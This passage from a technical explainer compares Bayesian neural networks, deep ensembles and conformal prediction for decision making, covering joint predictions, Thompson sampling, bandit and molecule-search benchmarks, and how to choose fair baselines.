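If the 90th-lowest shortfall is 4, the pharmacy orders 116.8 instead of 112.8. Next week's shortfall is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 weeks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the order is large enough.

For a diagnosis, the method produces a set of labels. The score of a past case can be 1 minus the probability that the network gave to its true label. With *n* past cases and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score ranked ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set *C*(*x*) for a new patient contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold, and

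$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee does not require a correct model or prior. It holds even for a poor network, although a poor network produces larger sets. Its main condition is *exchangeability*, meaning that the past cases and the new one must be equally likely to have occurred in any order. A new scanner or a seasonal change in demand can break this condition.

The guarantee is also an average over cases and does not apply to each patient or week, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* stresses. Suppose demand has a standard deviation of 10 in calm weeks and 20 in busy ones, and each kind makes up half the weeks, but the network cannot tell them apart. A fixed order of 119 meets demand in 90% of all weeks, 97% of calm weeks and only 83% of busy ones. The average cost is 28.7 units, compared with 26.3 if the pharmacy knew which weeks were busy. No method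 can guarantee coverage for every input without assumptions about the data, but a forecaster that recognises busy weeks, Bayesian or not, can still reduce the cost.

### Acting on a prediction set

A prediction set does not show how probable each of its members is. A patient with the set {ill, healthy} could have a risk of illness of 0.06 or 0.5. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* concludes that there is no single best way for someone who minimises expected loss to act on such a set. If the clinic treats everyone whose set includes "ill", its expected loss on the patient at 0.06 is 0.94, compared with 0.54 without treatment.

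Prediction sets suit a different goal. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider people who want a floor under their utility that holds in at least a share 1 − α of cases, and who want that floor to be as high as possible on average. Financial analysts call such a floor the value at risk. Kiyani and colleagues prove that well-designed prediction sets contain all the information that these people need. The best rule is to choose the action whose worst result within the set is best:

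$$a(x)=\arg\max_a\,\min_{y\in C(x)}u(a,y)$$

They designed an algorithm that uses the user's utilities to build the sets, and tested it on chest X-rays showing healthy lungs, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The main baseline recalibrated the same network's probabilities and chose the action with the highest expected utility. This baseline had the highest average utility, but it recommended no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. With α = 0.02, the new algorithm reduced that share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. On film recommendations with α = 0.05, it recommended 75% fewer films that users disliked, and average utility fell by 15%.

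The result for COVID-19 follows partly from the utilities. Doing nothing was worth 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while further testing was worth 4 and 8, respectively. If these are the only two possible conditions, doing nothing is the better choice until the risk of COVID-19 reaches 43%. A hospital that finds this cut-off unacceptable has probably underestimated the harm of missed cases. If a missed case were worth −90 instead of 0, the cut-off would be about 6%, and maximizing ordinary expected utility would lead to far more tests.

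A rule based only on the set has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out rare large losses outside the set. Suppose the clinic's set for a patient is {healthy}, with α = 0.05. Withholding treatment has a worst loss of 0 within the set, so a clinic following the rule would withhold it, however harmful a missed case would be.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct this by minimising the worst expected loss that is consistent with the set's coverage. If ℓ<sub>in</sub> is an action's largest loss inside the set and ℓ<sub>out</sub> its largest loss outside, the quantity to minimise is

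$$\ell_{\text{in}}(a)+\alpha\,\max\big(\ell_{\text{out}}(a)-\ell_{\text{in}}(a),\,0\big)$$

For this patient, treatment scores 1 and withholding it scores 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, so the clinic still does not treat. If a missed case caused a loss of 100 units, withholding treatment would score 5 and the clinic would treat. In experiments, Wang and Dobriban's method made fewer critical mistakes than the earlier rule, particularly when errors outside the set caused large losses. Their theory assumes that coverage holds for each input, but the sets in their experiments guarantee it only on average.

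Coverage can be 95% over all patients but much lower among those the clinic sends home untreated. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) therefore builds prediction sets whose coverage guarantee holds separately for each recommended action.

Another problem is that past records often show only the result of the action taken. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) calibrates on past cases where the action matches the one its new policy recommends, and weights each case by one divided by the probability of that action. If doctors treated only one in ten patients of a certain kind, each treated patient counts ten times. A few such records can determine the calibration threshold.

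## Decisions that also gather information

A clinic usually sees only the result of the action it took, so each decision also determines which data it will have for the next one. The proof that disagreement among sampled networks doesn't matter in a one-off choice doesn't account for this effect. When an action can provide information, it matters whether a probability of 0.5 comes from noise or from ignorance.

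### Two coins

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference with two coins. The fair coin lands heads half the time. The mystery coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and both possibilities are equally likely. Suppose a player has ten flips, chooses a coin before each one and earns 1 unit for every head.

Flipping the fair coin ten times earns 5 units on average. The player does better by trying the mystery coin first. If it lands heads, the player keeps flipping it and earns 10. If it lands tails, the player switches to the fair coin for the other nine flips and earns 4.5 on average. The expected total is (10 + 4.5)/2 = 7.25.

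On the first flip, both coins have an expected payoff of 0.5. The mystery coin is better only because the player can use its result to choose which coin to flip next. With *n* flips, its advantage is (*n* − 1)/4 units.

A player who always picks the coin with the higher current probability of heads can miss this advantage. Suppose the mystery coin has a 45% chance of being the kind that always lands heads. That player sticks with the fair coin and earns 5 on average, while trying the mystery coin first would earn an average of 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 4.5 ≈ 6.98.

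The coins are like the two patients who each have an averaged risk of 0.5. Every sampled network gives the fair coin a probability of 0.5. For the mystery coin, half the networks give a probability of 1 and half give 0.

The clinic faces a similar choice when it can order a test. Suppose half the sampled networks give a patient a risk of 0.05 and half give 0.95, and a blood test would show which half is right. Treating at once has an expected loss of 0.50. After the test, the clinic would withhold treatment if the risk is 0.05 (an expected loss of 0.45) and treat if it is 0.95 (an expected loss of 0.05). The average is 0.25, so the test is worth up to 0.25 units. If every network gives 0.5, the test can't help. It also can't help this patient if half the networks give 0.15 and half give 0.85, because the clinic would treat in both cases.

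### Predicting several outcomes together

A marginal prediction is about one outcome, and a joint prediction is about several. For a single flip, the coins have the same marginal prediction. Two flips of the same coin are enough to tell them apart:

| | Two heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mystery coin | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

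A Bayesian network computes a joint prediction for τ inputs by multiplying the probabilities within each sampled network and then averaging over the networks:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_\tau\mid x_1,\dots,x_\tau,D)\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\prod_{i=1}^{\tau}p(y_i\mid x_i,w_s)$$

The order matters when multiplying probabilities within each network and averaging across networks. For two heads with the mystery coin, half of the networks give 1 × 1 and half give 0 × 0, which averages 0.5. Averaging first would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the answer for the fair coin. With a single network there is nothing to average, so the joint prediction is always the product of the marginal predictions.

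The joint log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the whole list of outcomes. On one flip, someone who mistakes the mystery coin for a fair one has a log loss of 0.69, the same as someone who describes it correctly. Over ten flips, the correct description still has a loss of 0.69, because it gives a probability of 0.5 to whichever run occurs. The mistaken one gives that run a probability of 1/1,024 and has a loss of 6.93.

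Joint predictions can also matter when decisions aren't made in sequence. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that recommends two films, with the goal that the customer likes at least one. The customer is equally likely to be either of two types.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that type A likes it | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
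| Chance that type B likes it | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

If the service goes by the averages, it picks films 3 and 4, and the probability that the customer dislikes both is 0.27 × 0.50, or about 13%. Films 1 and 2 have lower averages, but the customer will almost certainly like one of them.

Wen and colleagues also prove how much a decision can suffer from an inaccurate joint prediction. Let *P* be the joint prediction of the exact posterior and *P̂* an approximation, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Choosing the best action under *P̂* loses at most

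$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)}$$

in expected reward, compared with choosing the best action under *P*. The proof rests on Pinsker's inequality, by which the expected reward of any one action differs between the two distributions by at most √(KL/2). The approximation can make the chosen action look too good by that much and the best action look too bad by the same amount, so the total loss is at most twice √(KL/2), which equals √(2KL). To cover many possible training sets, the theorem uses the average divergence.

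A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the loss to 0.2. A divergence of 0.5 or more gives no useful guarantee, because the limit is at least 1, the whole range of rewards. The loss is measured relative to the exact posterior, so the guarantee doesn't protect against a bad prior. For a decision that depends on a single outcome, only the marginal prediction has to be accurate for the theorem to apply.

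Wen and colleagues prove that a learner that updates a fixed set of parameters after each example, without storing the old data, must retain information about joint predictions to make good marginal ones later. For example, after each coin lands heads once, the correct probability of another head rises from 0.5 to 1 for the mystery coin but stays at 0.5 for the fair coin. A learner that has stored only "0.5" for each coin can't make both updates.

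Wang, Sun and Grosse questioned the usefulness of joint scores in 2021, arguing that marginal scores almost entirely determine them in practice. Wen and colleagues reply that low joint loss ensures good decisions, while low marginal loss does not. Both positions may be right. If the test inputs are largely unrelated, their outcomes are nearly independent, and a joint score is close to the sum of the marginal scores. A joint score adds information only when the test includes inputs whose outcomes depend on the same unknown.

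### Thompson sampling

A bandit problem is a series of choices in which the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. In a contextual bandit, each choice also comes with information about the case, such as a patient's scan. Regret here is how much less reward the learner gets than one that always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is a simple way to use a posterior in such problems:

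1. Draw one network at random from the posterior.
2. Use that network to predict the reward of every available action.
3. Take the action with the highest predicted reward.
4. Observe the reward of that action.
5. Update the posterior with the new observation and start again.

In the coin example, a sampled network predicts either 1 or 0 for the mystery coin, so the player has an even chance of trying it on the first flip. If the player flips the fair coin instead, the posterior doesn't change, and the chance is the same on the next flip. Over ten flips this earns 7.00 units on average, compared with 7.25 for the best plan and 5 for the fair coin alone. The gap from the best plan is about a quarter of a unit however many flips there are, because the player rarely waits long before trying the mystery coin.

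Thompson sampling is not optimal in general. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) point out in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* that it never takes an action that has no chance of being the best, even if that action would reveal a lot about the others. It also ignores how much time is left, so it may still explore on the last flip, when information has no further use.

Wen and colleagues analyse a version that needs only joint predictions. For *K* actions with yes-or-no rewards, its regret after *T* steps is at most

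$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 KT\ln K}+\Big(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\Big)T$$

where the model predicts τ future outcomes of every action together, and ε is the largest average divergence of that prediction from the exact one. With 10 actions and 10,000 steps, the first part is 339 units, or 0.03 per step. Even if the predictions are exact (ε = 0) and cover 5,000 outcomes of every action, the τ term adds 0.1 per step. The theorem shows that accurate joint predictions are enough for good exploration, but its numbers are too loose to choose between models.

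### The Neural Testbed

Osband and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether popular methods give good joint predictions. It generates problems from random neural networks, each of which takes two numbers as input and outputs the probabilities of two classes. A method trains on between 1 and 1,000 labelled points from one of these networks and predicts the labels of new points, either singly or ten at a time. The loss in the table is the extra log loss compared with a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Osband and colleagues tuned every method, including the single network.

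| Method | Calibration error | Marginal loss | Joint loss, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel (one network generates the weights of another) | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
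| Stochastic-gradient sampling | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods barely differ on marginal loss. On joint loss, the last three methods are much better than a single network, while the deep ensemble, dropout and variational inference are about as good as one. A single network treats the ten outcomes as independent, so its joint loss should be about ten times its marginal loss, or 1.29, which is close to the reported figure. The sampler's joint loss is 0.947, while ten times its marginal loss is 1.22, so most of its advantage comes from predicting how the outcomes depend on one another. Calibration error would have been a poor guide, since the ensemble with prior functions has the worst calibration error but the second-best joint loss.

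A prior function is a second network with random weights that training never changes. Each ensemble member outputs the sum of its own trainable network and its own prior function. Where there are training data, the trainable network learns to compensate for the prior function, so the members agree. They disagree elsewhere because nothing corrects for their different prior functions. Members of an ordinary deep ensemble can make similar predictions even far from the data. Prior functions helped most when training data were scarce, and their benefit grew with the number of outcomes that the models predicted together.

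The ensemble had an advantage in this test, because Osband and colleagues drew its prior functions from the same process that generated the problems. A real user doesn't have access to that process. The sampler did best without that advantage, but it needed orders of magnitude more computation even on these tiny problems.

Osband and colleagues then used each method for Thompson sampling in bandit problems with 1,000 actions and 50,000 steps. They left out the sampler because it required too much computation. Methods with a lower joint loss on the testbed had clearly lower regret, while marginal loss had no significant relationship with regret. When they varied the design of the generating networks, the ranking by joint loss stayed largely the same, but the ranking by marginal loss sometimes reversed.

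This is good evidence that marginal loss can miss what matters for exploration, but weaker evidence that joint loss predicts regret in general. The six methods in the bandit test had marginal losses between 0.128 and 0.130, too close to predict differences in regret. Their joint losses fall into two groups, with the hypermodel and the ensemble with prior functions in the first and the remaining four methods in the second. Both of the better methods use random prior functions, so the correlation may largely show that prior functions help on problems of this kind.

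### Bandits made from real data

Riquelme and colleagues had already tested Thompson sampling on bandits made from real datasets. For each case, the learner picks an action and sees only that action's reward. The table gives results for seven methods with default settings. Regret is a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, averaged over 50 runs. The average rank compares every configuration tested across all the real-data problems, and random choice averaged 51.

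| Method | Average rank | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, exact posterior | 13.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 61.9 |
| Network with a Bayesian last layer | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 |
| Networks trained on resampled data | 22.4 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 73.4 |
| Single network, occasional random action | 23.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 27.4 | 12.4 | 69.7 |
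| Single network, always the best prediction | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 30.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 17.6 | 66.2 |
| Variational inference | 39.8 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 71.4 |

A linear model with no neural network had the best average rank, and its exact posterior helped. The model's average rank was 25.3 when it always took the action it predicted to be best, 18.1 when it took a random action 1% of the time, and 13.9 when it used Thompson sampling with the exact posterior. On Statlog, which needs a more flexible model, the linear model did much worse than every neural method in the table except variational inference.

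The Bayesian last layer is a compromise in which an ordinary network learns a useful description of each case and an exact Bayesian linear regression predicts rewards from it. With tuned settings, its average rank improved to 17.4, compared with between 28.7 and 30.7 for the three versions of the single network.

Variational inference did badly mainly because its uncertainty estimates take a long time to train. A bandit learner has to update its model every few steps and can't train to convergence each time. Riquelme and colleagues checked this explanation on linear models, where they could compute the ideal variational solution. Longer training brought the results closer to that solution, but they never matched it. The amount of training affected the results far more than the gap between the ideal variational solution and the exact posterior did.

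Bad estimates can also perpetuate themselves, because a learner that wrongly settles on one action collects data only about that action. Its approximate posterior may then closely match the exact posterior for those data, even though its regret is already very high. Closeness to the exact posterior on a fixed dataset is therefore a poor guide to how an approximation will perform in a bandit.

On many of the real datasets, the randomness of ordinary training caused enough exploration by itself. Riquelme and colleagues therefore designed the *wheel bandit*, in which exploration is essential. Each case is a random point in a circle. One safe action always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four usually give 1.0, but near the rim one of them gives 50, and which one depends on the quadrant. If the rim zone begins at 95% of the radius, fewer than 10% of the points fall in it, and a learner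 that settles on the safe action never receives the large reward. The Bayesian last layer did almost ten times better on this problem than the greedy networks, dropout or the networks trained on resampled data.

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Anand and Liaw, 2025) reports a newer comparison on six real datasets. The methods were Thompson sampling with Langevin dynamics, which is a form of stochastic-gradient sampling; a single network that sometimes acted at random; and NeuralUCB, which adds a bonus to the predicted reward of actions whose rewards are less certain. The table shows total regret, averaged over five runs.

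| Dataset | Posterior sampling | Single network, occasional random action | NeuralUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,457 | 2,658 | 2,444 |
| Covertype | 7,594 | 4,629 | 4,798 |
| Magic Telescope | 2,220 | 2,005 | 2,112 |
| Mushroom | 351 | 154 | 214 |
| Shuttle | 210 | 372 | 2,981 |
| MNIST | 1,706 | 1,905 | 1,719 |

The single network had the lowest regret on three datasets, posterior sampling on two and NeuralUCB on one. Some of these wins mean little because the results varied a lot between runs. On Shuttle, the standard deviation of the single network's regret was 426, which is more than its average. The clearest difference is on Covertype, where posterior sampling had about 64% more regret than the single network.

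Anand and Liaw also tried "feel-good" Thompson sampling, which favours networks that predict high rewards so that the learner explores more. In theory this improves the worst-case regret of linear models, but with neural networks it usually did no better than ordinary Thompson sampling and was sometimes much worse. They suspect that training noise already provides plenty of exploration, and that the extra optimism pushes an inaccurate sampler towards implausible weights.

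### Searching for the best candidate

In some problems only the best result counts, for example when a chemist looks for the most potent molecule and each measurement is expensive. For such searches, Bayesian optimisation uses a surrogate model, which predicts the results of untested candidates, and a rule for choosing which candidate to test next. A common rule is to choose the one with the highest *expected improvement*, the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting any result that doesn't beat it as zero.

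Suppose the best result so far is 10. One candidate will certainly score 10.5, so its expected improvement is 0.5. Another has a predicted mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 3, which gives an expected improvement of 0.96. The rule ranks the uncertain candidate first for testing, although its mean is lower.

*A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) compared surrogates on standard test functions and on real problems such as pest control and mobile-phone coverage. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that users can update exactly. No surrogate was best on every problem. Gaussian processes did best on phone coverage and on a simulated lunar landing, while Bayesian neural networks were clearly better on pest control. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was generally the best way to approximate the posterior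 of an ordinary-sized network. Deep ensembles did surprisingly poorly with few measurements but much better with many.

Infinitely wide networks were the strongest Bayesian networks on problems with many inputs. They are Gaussian processes whose assumptions come from the network's design, so their posteriors need no approximation.

Li and colleagues also combined the mean prediction of one surrogate with the uncertainty of another. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the infinitely wide networks often had better means than the Gaussian process, while the Gaussian process had better uncertainty estimates. A Bayesian network may therefore find better candidates because its predictions are more accurate rather than because its uncertainty estimates are better. The study didn't include a baseline that tested the top predictions of a single network without using uncertainty, so it can't show how much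 the uncertainty estimates helped.

#### Choosing what to label

Active learning uses similar reasoning to decide which examples to label, usually to make a model more accurate. A common rule picks the inputs whose labels are expected to provide the most information about the weights. If half the sampled networks give 0.05 for a scan and half give 0.95, its label provides 0.49 nats of information about which networks are right. If all the networks give 0.5, the label provides none. Someone who relies on a single network that outputs 0.5 for both scans may waste labels on noise.

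However, a label that is informative about the weights may not be useful to the clinic. Labelling a scan on which the networks split between 0.15 and 0.85 gives 0.27 units of information, but the clinic would treat the patient at either probability. The label is useful only if what the networks learn from it changes another patient's treatment.

Random choice is the natural baseline for guided choice. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) included it in a simulated search for molecules that block EGFR, a common target of cancer drugs. The pool had 46,000 compounds, of which 13,201 were known inhibitors and the rest were computer-generated. Each search began with 100 compounds and tested 25 more in each of 50 rounds.

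When a laboratory tests 25 compounds at once, it needs joint predictions for the same reason the film service does. If the predictions for two similar molecules depend on the same guess about chemistry, the molecules will probably succeed or fail together, so a batch should cover several guesses. The rule in the table picks the batch with the highest expected best result.

The models were *epinets*, in which a small added network receives a list of random numbers as extra input. Each list produces one complete set of predictions, so drawing thousands of samples is fast. Each epinet also has a fixed prior function, which Wang-Henderson and colleagues designed differently for each variant. On artificial test functions, the variants had similar marginal losses but different joint losses. The score in the table is the average potency of the ten best compounds found, on a logarithmic scale where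 the most potent compound in the pool scores 1.

| Model and way of choosing | Score | Potency relative to random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.830 | 1.0× |
| Single network, highest predictions | 0.869 | 2.8× |
| Epinet, linear prior function | 0.897 | 5.9× |
| Epinet, wave-like prior function | 0.904 | 7.1× |
| Epinet, pretrained prior function | 0.913 | 9.0× |

A single network with no measure of its own uncertainty achieved nearly half of the best model's gain over random choice (0.039 of 0.083). The best epinet still found compounds about three times as potent as the single network's, and it matched the single network's best compound in about a fifth as many rounds.

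Two features of the experiment favour the epinets. Wang-Henderson and colleagues labelled the artificial compounds with a Gaussian process and pretrained the best prior function on samples from a similar one with different settings. They also compared the epinets with a single network that used a different selection rule, so the table doesn't show how much the model and the rule each contributed. A single network that picked high-scoring but dissimilar molecules, or a deep ensemble with the same batch rule as the epinets, would have been a stronger baseline.

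A second experiment used laboratory measurements of 50,000 compounds from the drug company Terray Therapeutics. Epinets that chose batches jointly found a better compound in the first round than the single network. Performance fell when Wang-Henderson and colleagues used 10 samples instead of 5,000. This matters for deep ensembles, which rarely have more than a few members.

### Does exploration need a Bayesian posterior?

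In the Neural Testbed, both the sampler and the ensemble with prior functions had lower joint loss than a single network. The ensemble achieved 84% of the sampler's reduction with much less training and without sampling from the posterior.

Whether such an ensemble counts as non-Bayesian is partly a matter of definition. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that even an ordinary deep ensemble performs a kind of Bayesian averaging, with a prior that the data help to choose. Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks*, change the ensemble slightly to bring it closer to the posterior. Weight decay normally pulls every network's weights towards zero, which makes the networks more alike. In an anchored ensemble, the penalty pulls each network towards its own random starting weights θ<sub>0</sub>:

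$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2+\frac{\lambda}{N}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples and λ sets the strength of the pull. Pearce and colleagues prove that the trained networks are samples from the posterior if the likelihood is a Gaussian function of the weights and training finds the exact minimum. In a real network, the likelihood is exactly Gaussian only as a function of the last layer's weights.

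In a small experiment by Pearce and colleagues, in which a program learned to balance a pole on a cart, a more faithful posterior did not produce better decisions. Thompson sampling with ten anchored networks earned about the same total reward over 1,000 attempts as a single network that sometimes acted at random, although it learned more steadily. Anchored ensembles did no better than ordinary ones, and the number of networks made little difference. Pearce and colleagues note that the task had no noise and suspect that the methods would perform differently on harder problems.

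Ordinary ensembles have failed on problems that require more exploration. In the wheel bandit, an ensemble of networks trained on resampled data did about as badly as a single network. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the large payoffs were so rare that all the networks agreed on the safe action, and the learner kept choosing it.

Computation is another obstacle. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025), which concerns networks that build objects such as molecules step by step, treats ensembles as too computationally demanding for large models and uses an added network like the epinet instead. This takes less computation, but the user still has to choose a prior function. In the molecule search, that choice changed the potency of the compounds found by a factor of about 1.5 (9.0 against 5.9), with the same data and selection rule.

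## Which baselines make the comparison fair

In several of the comparisons so far, a deep ensemble did as well as a Bayesian neural network or better. Researchers disagree about whether such a result counts against Bayesian methods, because some regard the ensemble as Bayesian too.

### Is a deep ensemble Bayesian?

In *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025) treat deep ensembles as the non-Bayesian alternative. They describe the spread of an ensemble's predictions as a practical but heuristic measure of uncertainty, because it does not come from a well-defined Bayesian model.

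Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, call this division arbitrary. Every Bayesian method for large networks only approximates the average over the posterior, and Wilson and Izmailov argue that ensembles often come closer to it than the usual alternatives. A user can typically average only 10 to 100 networks, so these should all fit the data well but differ from one another. Retraining from a new random start tends to reach a different region of the weights each time. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation usually draw all their samples from one region, where the networks make similar predictions.

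In the earlier example, networks A and B predict risks of 2% and 35%, which average about 12% under the posterior. An approximation centred on A gives 2% however many samples it draws. If one ordinary training run finds A and another finds B, an ensemble of the two gives 18.5%. That is too high, because the ensemble counts both networks equally, but it leads the clinic to the right action.

Wilson and Izmailov describe a small regression problem with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference. Each extra ensemble member brought the predictions closer to the reference, while extra samples from a variational posterior barely helped. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble also agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo more often than variational inference did.

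An ensemble can also win because it departs from the posterior. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble was more accurate than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so imitating the posterior can't explain its lead there. Wilson and Izmailov accept that a closer approximation to the posterior average can do worse when the test data differ from the training data.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* makes a stronger claim, that the ensemble's average is exactly Bayesian. Empirical Bayes means learning the prior from the data, here by choosing the prior under which the training data are most probable on average. An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so the best prior puts all its probability on weight settings that reach the maximum likelihood *c*. The likelihood is the same for all of them, and Bayes' rule returns the prior unchanged:

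$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{c\,p(w)}{c}=p(w)$$

If every member of an ensemble reaches the maximum, the members make up both such a prior and its posterior, so averaging their predictions involves no approximation.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't distinguish ensembles from single networks. A prior that puts all its probability on one best-fitting network meets the same conditions, so a single network would also count as exactly Bayesian. Real networks also rarely reach the maximum, because weight decay and early stopping (ending training when results on held-out data stop improving) prevent it. The guarantee of the lowest average loss requires the prior from which the world was drawn, not one fitted afterwards. The paper acknowledges that its prior may be too strong, since a posterior that equals the prior makes Bayesian inference trivial. It also reports that Wild and colleagues, who kept the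 prior fixed in a 2024 analysis, concluded that ensembles are not Bayesian unless the members train jointly with a term that rewards diversity.

Suppose, in an invented case, that the clinic loses 0.50 units per patient with a single network, 0.47 with a variational network and 0.44 with a deep ensemble. What the ensemble's win proves depends on the view:

| View of the ensemble | What its win over the variational network shows |
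|---|---|
| Non-Bayesian rival | A simpler method beat the Bayesian one |
| Approximate Bayesian average | Averaging over the posterior works, and retraining approximates it better than variational inference does |
| Bayesian average with a learned prior | Averaging works, and the fixed Gaussian prior may have been the problem |

The clinic should use the ensemble under all three views. Researchers can avoid most of the dispute by naming the training procedures and reporting two gaps separately. The gap between 0.50 and 0.44 is the gain from averaging retrained networks. The gap between 0.44 and 0.47 shows whether a method that explicitly targets the posterior improves on retraining, and here it does worse. "Bayesian" in a paper's title usually refers to such methods, so the baselines should include an ensemble, whatever we call it.

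### What a win over each baseline shows

| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Simple non-neural model, such as logistic regression | A neural network is worth using for this problem |
| Tuned single network | Something in the Bayesian training or averaging helps |
| The same network, recalibrated | The gain is more than a correction for overconfidence |
| Larger single network with the same total computation | Averaging is a better use of the computation than size |
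| Deep ensemble | Targeting the posterior helps more than retraining does |
| Interval method that needs no posterior | The posterior identifies which cases are uncertain |

Papers on Bayesian neural networks often leave out a non-neural baseline. Yet in the bandit problems of Riquelme and colleagues, a linear model had the best average rank. That model had an exact posterior, so the result was evidence for Bayesian methods but against neural networks. For the clinic, a comparable baseline might be a logistic regression on age and a few measurements from the scan.

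All the baselines need the same rule for choosing actions. If the rule for the Bayesian network is to treat at a 0.1 probability of illness, and the rule for the single network is to treat only when illness is more likely than not, part of the gap between them comes from the difference in rules, and that part can be large. In Cobb and colleagues' street-scene experiment, switching an ordinary network to the cost-aware rule raised utility about six times as much as then adding loss-calibrated training did.

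A recalibrated network is a demanding baseline for treat-or-not choices, because a Bayesian network usually has to rank the patients better to beat it. The larger network tests whether a Bayesian method makes good use of its extra computation. If the method needs five times as much computation as a single network, the clinic could instead train one network with about that much computation and act on its predictions. A larger network can't replace averaging in every task, though, because it still treats outcomes as independent. That hurts when exploration depends on joint predictions, as it did in the Neural Testbed.

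The interval method matters for decisions about amounts. In the vaccine example, recognising the busy weeks would save the pharmacy only 2.4 units a week compared with a fixed, conformally corrected order. A Bayesian network could save no more than that, and a quantile network that distinguished busy weeks from other weeks would save as much.

### Equal tuning, computation and data

A method that gets more tuning attempts looks better by chance alone. Suppose every configuration of two methods has a true loss of 0.47, and each validation measurement has a random error of 0.02. The best of 2 configurations will have an average validation loss of about 0.459, and the best of 20 about 0.433. Evaluating the chosen configurations on a test set removes this apparent gain, provided nobody has used the test set to choose between configurations.

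Equal tuning can mean the same number of attempts or the same thoroughness. Farris and colleagues searched over two settings for their ensemble (learning rate and batch size) and seven for their variational networks, including the width of the prior and the assumed noise. Sixty attempts cover two settings fairly well but seven only thinly. Practitioners choosing a method also find it harder to tune more settings, so a comparison meant to advise them should give each method the same number of attempts. A researcher who wants to know the best a method can do should keep searching until further attempts stop helping.

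Training and prediction also need separate accounts, because methods that are cheap in one can be expensive in the other:

| Method | Training runs | Storage | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 set of weights | 1 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 5 | 5 sets | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 64 samples | 1 | 1 set | 64 |
| Variational network, 20 samples | 1 | 2 numbers per weight | 20 |
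| Last-layer Laplace approximation | 1, plus a fit | 1 set, plus the last layer's spread | 1, plus samples of the last layer |

A hospital that reads a few hundred scans a day can run a network 64 times on each scan. A service that makes millions of predictions an hour may not be able to. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run on CIFAR-10 used enough computation to train roughly 300,000 ordinary networks for 200 passes through the training data each, and it was about one percentage point more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks. Nobody proposed that run as a practical method, but a reader who sees only the accuracy column might think it is one.

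Access to held-out data is the easiest condition to get wrong. Suppose the clinic sets aside some labelled patients and can use them to recalibrate either model, with these invented losses per patient:

| | As trained | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Bayesian network | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The Bayesian network's lead over the single network depends on which of them the clinic recalibrates. The lead is 0.03 if it recalibrates neither, 0.01 if it recalibrates both, and 0.05 if it recalibrates only the Bayesian network. If it recalibrates only the single network, the Bayesian network falls behind by 0.01. For a clinic choosing between them, the relevant comparison is the one with both recalibrated. Comparing them as trained tests only whether the posterior alone gives good probabilities.

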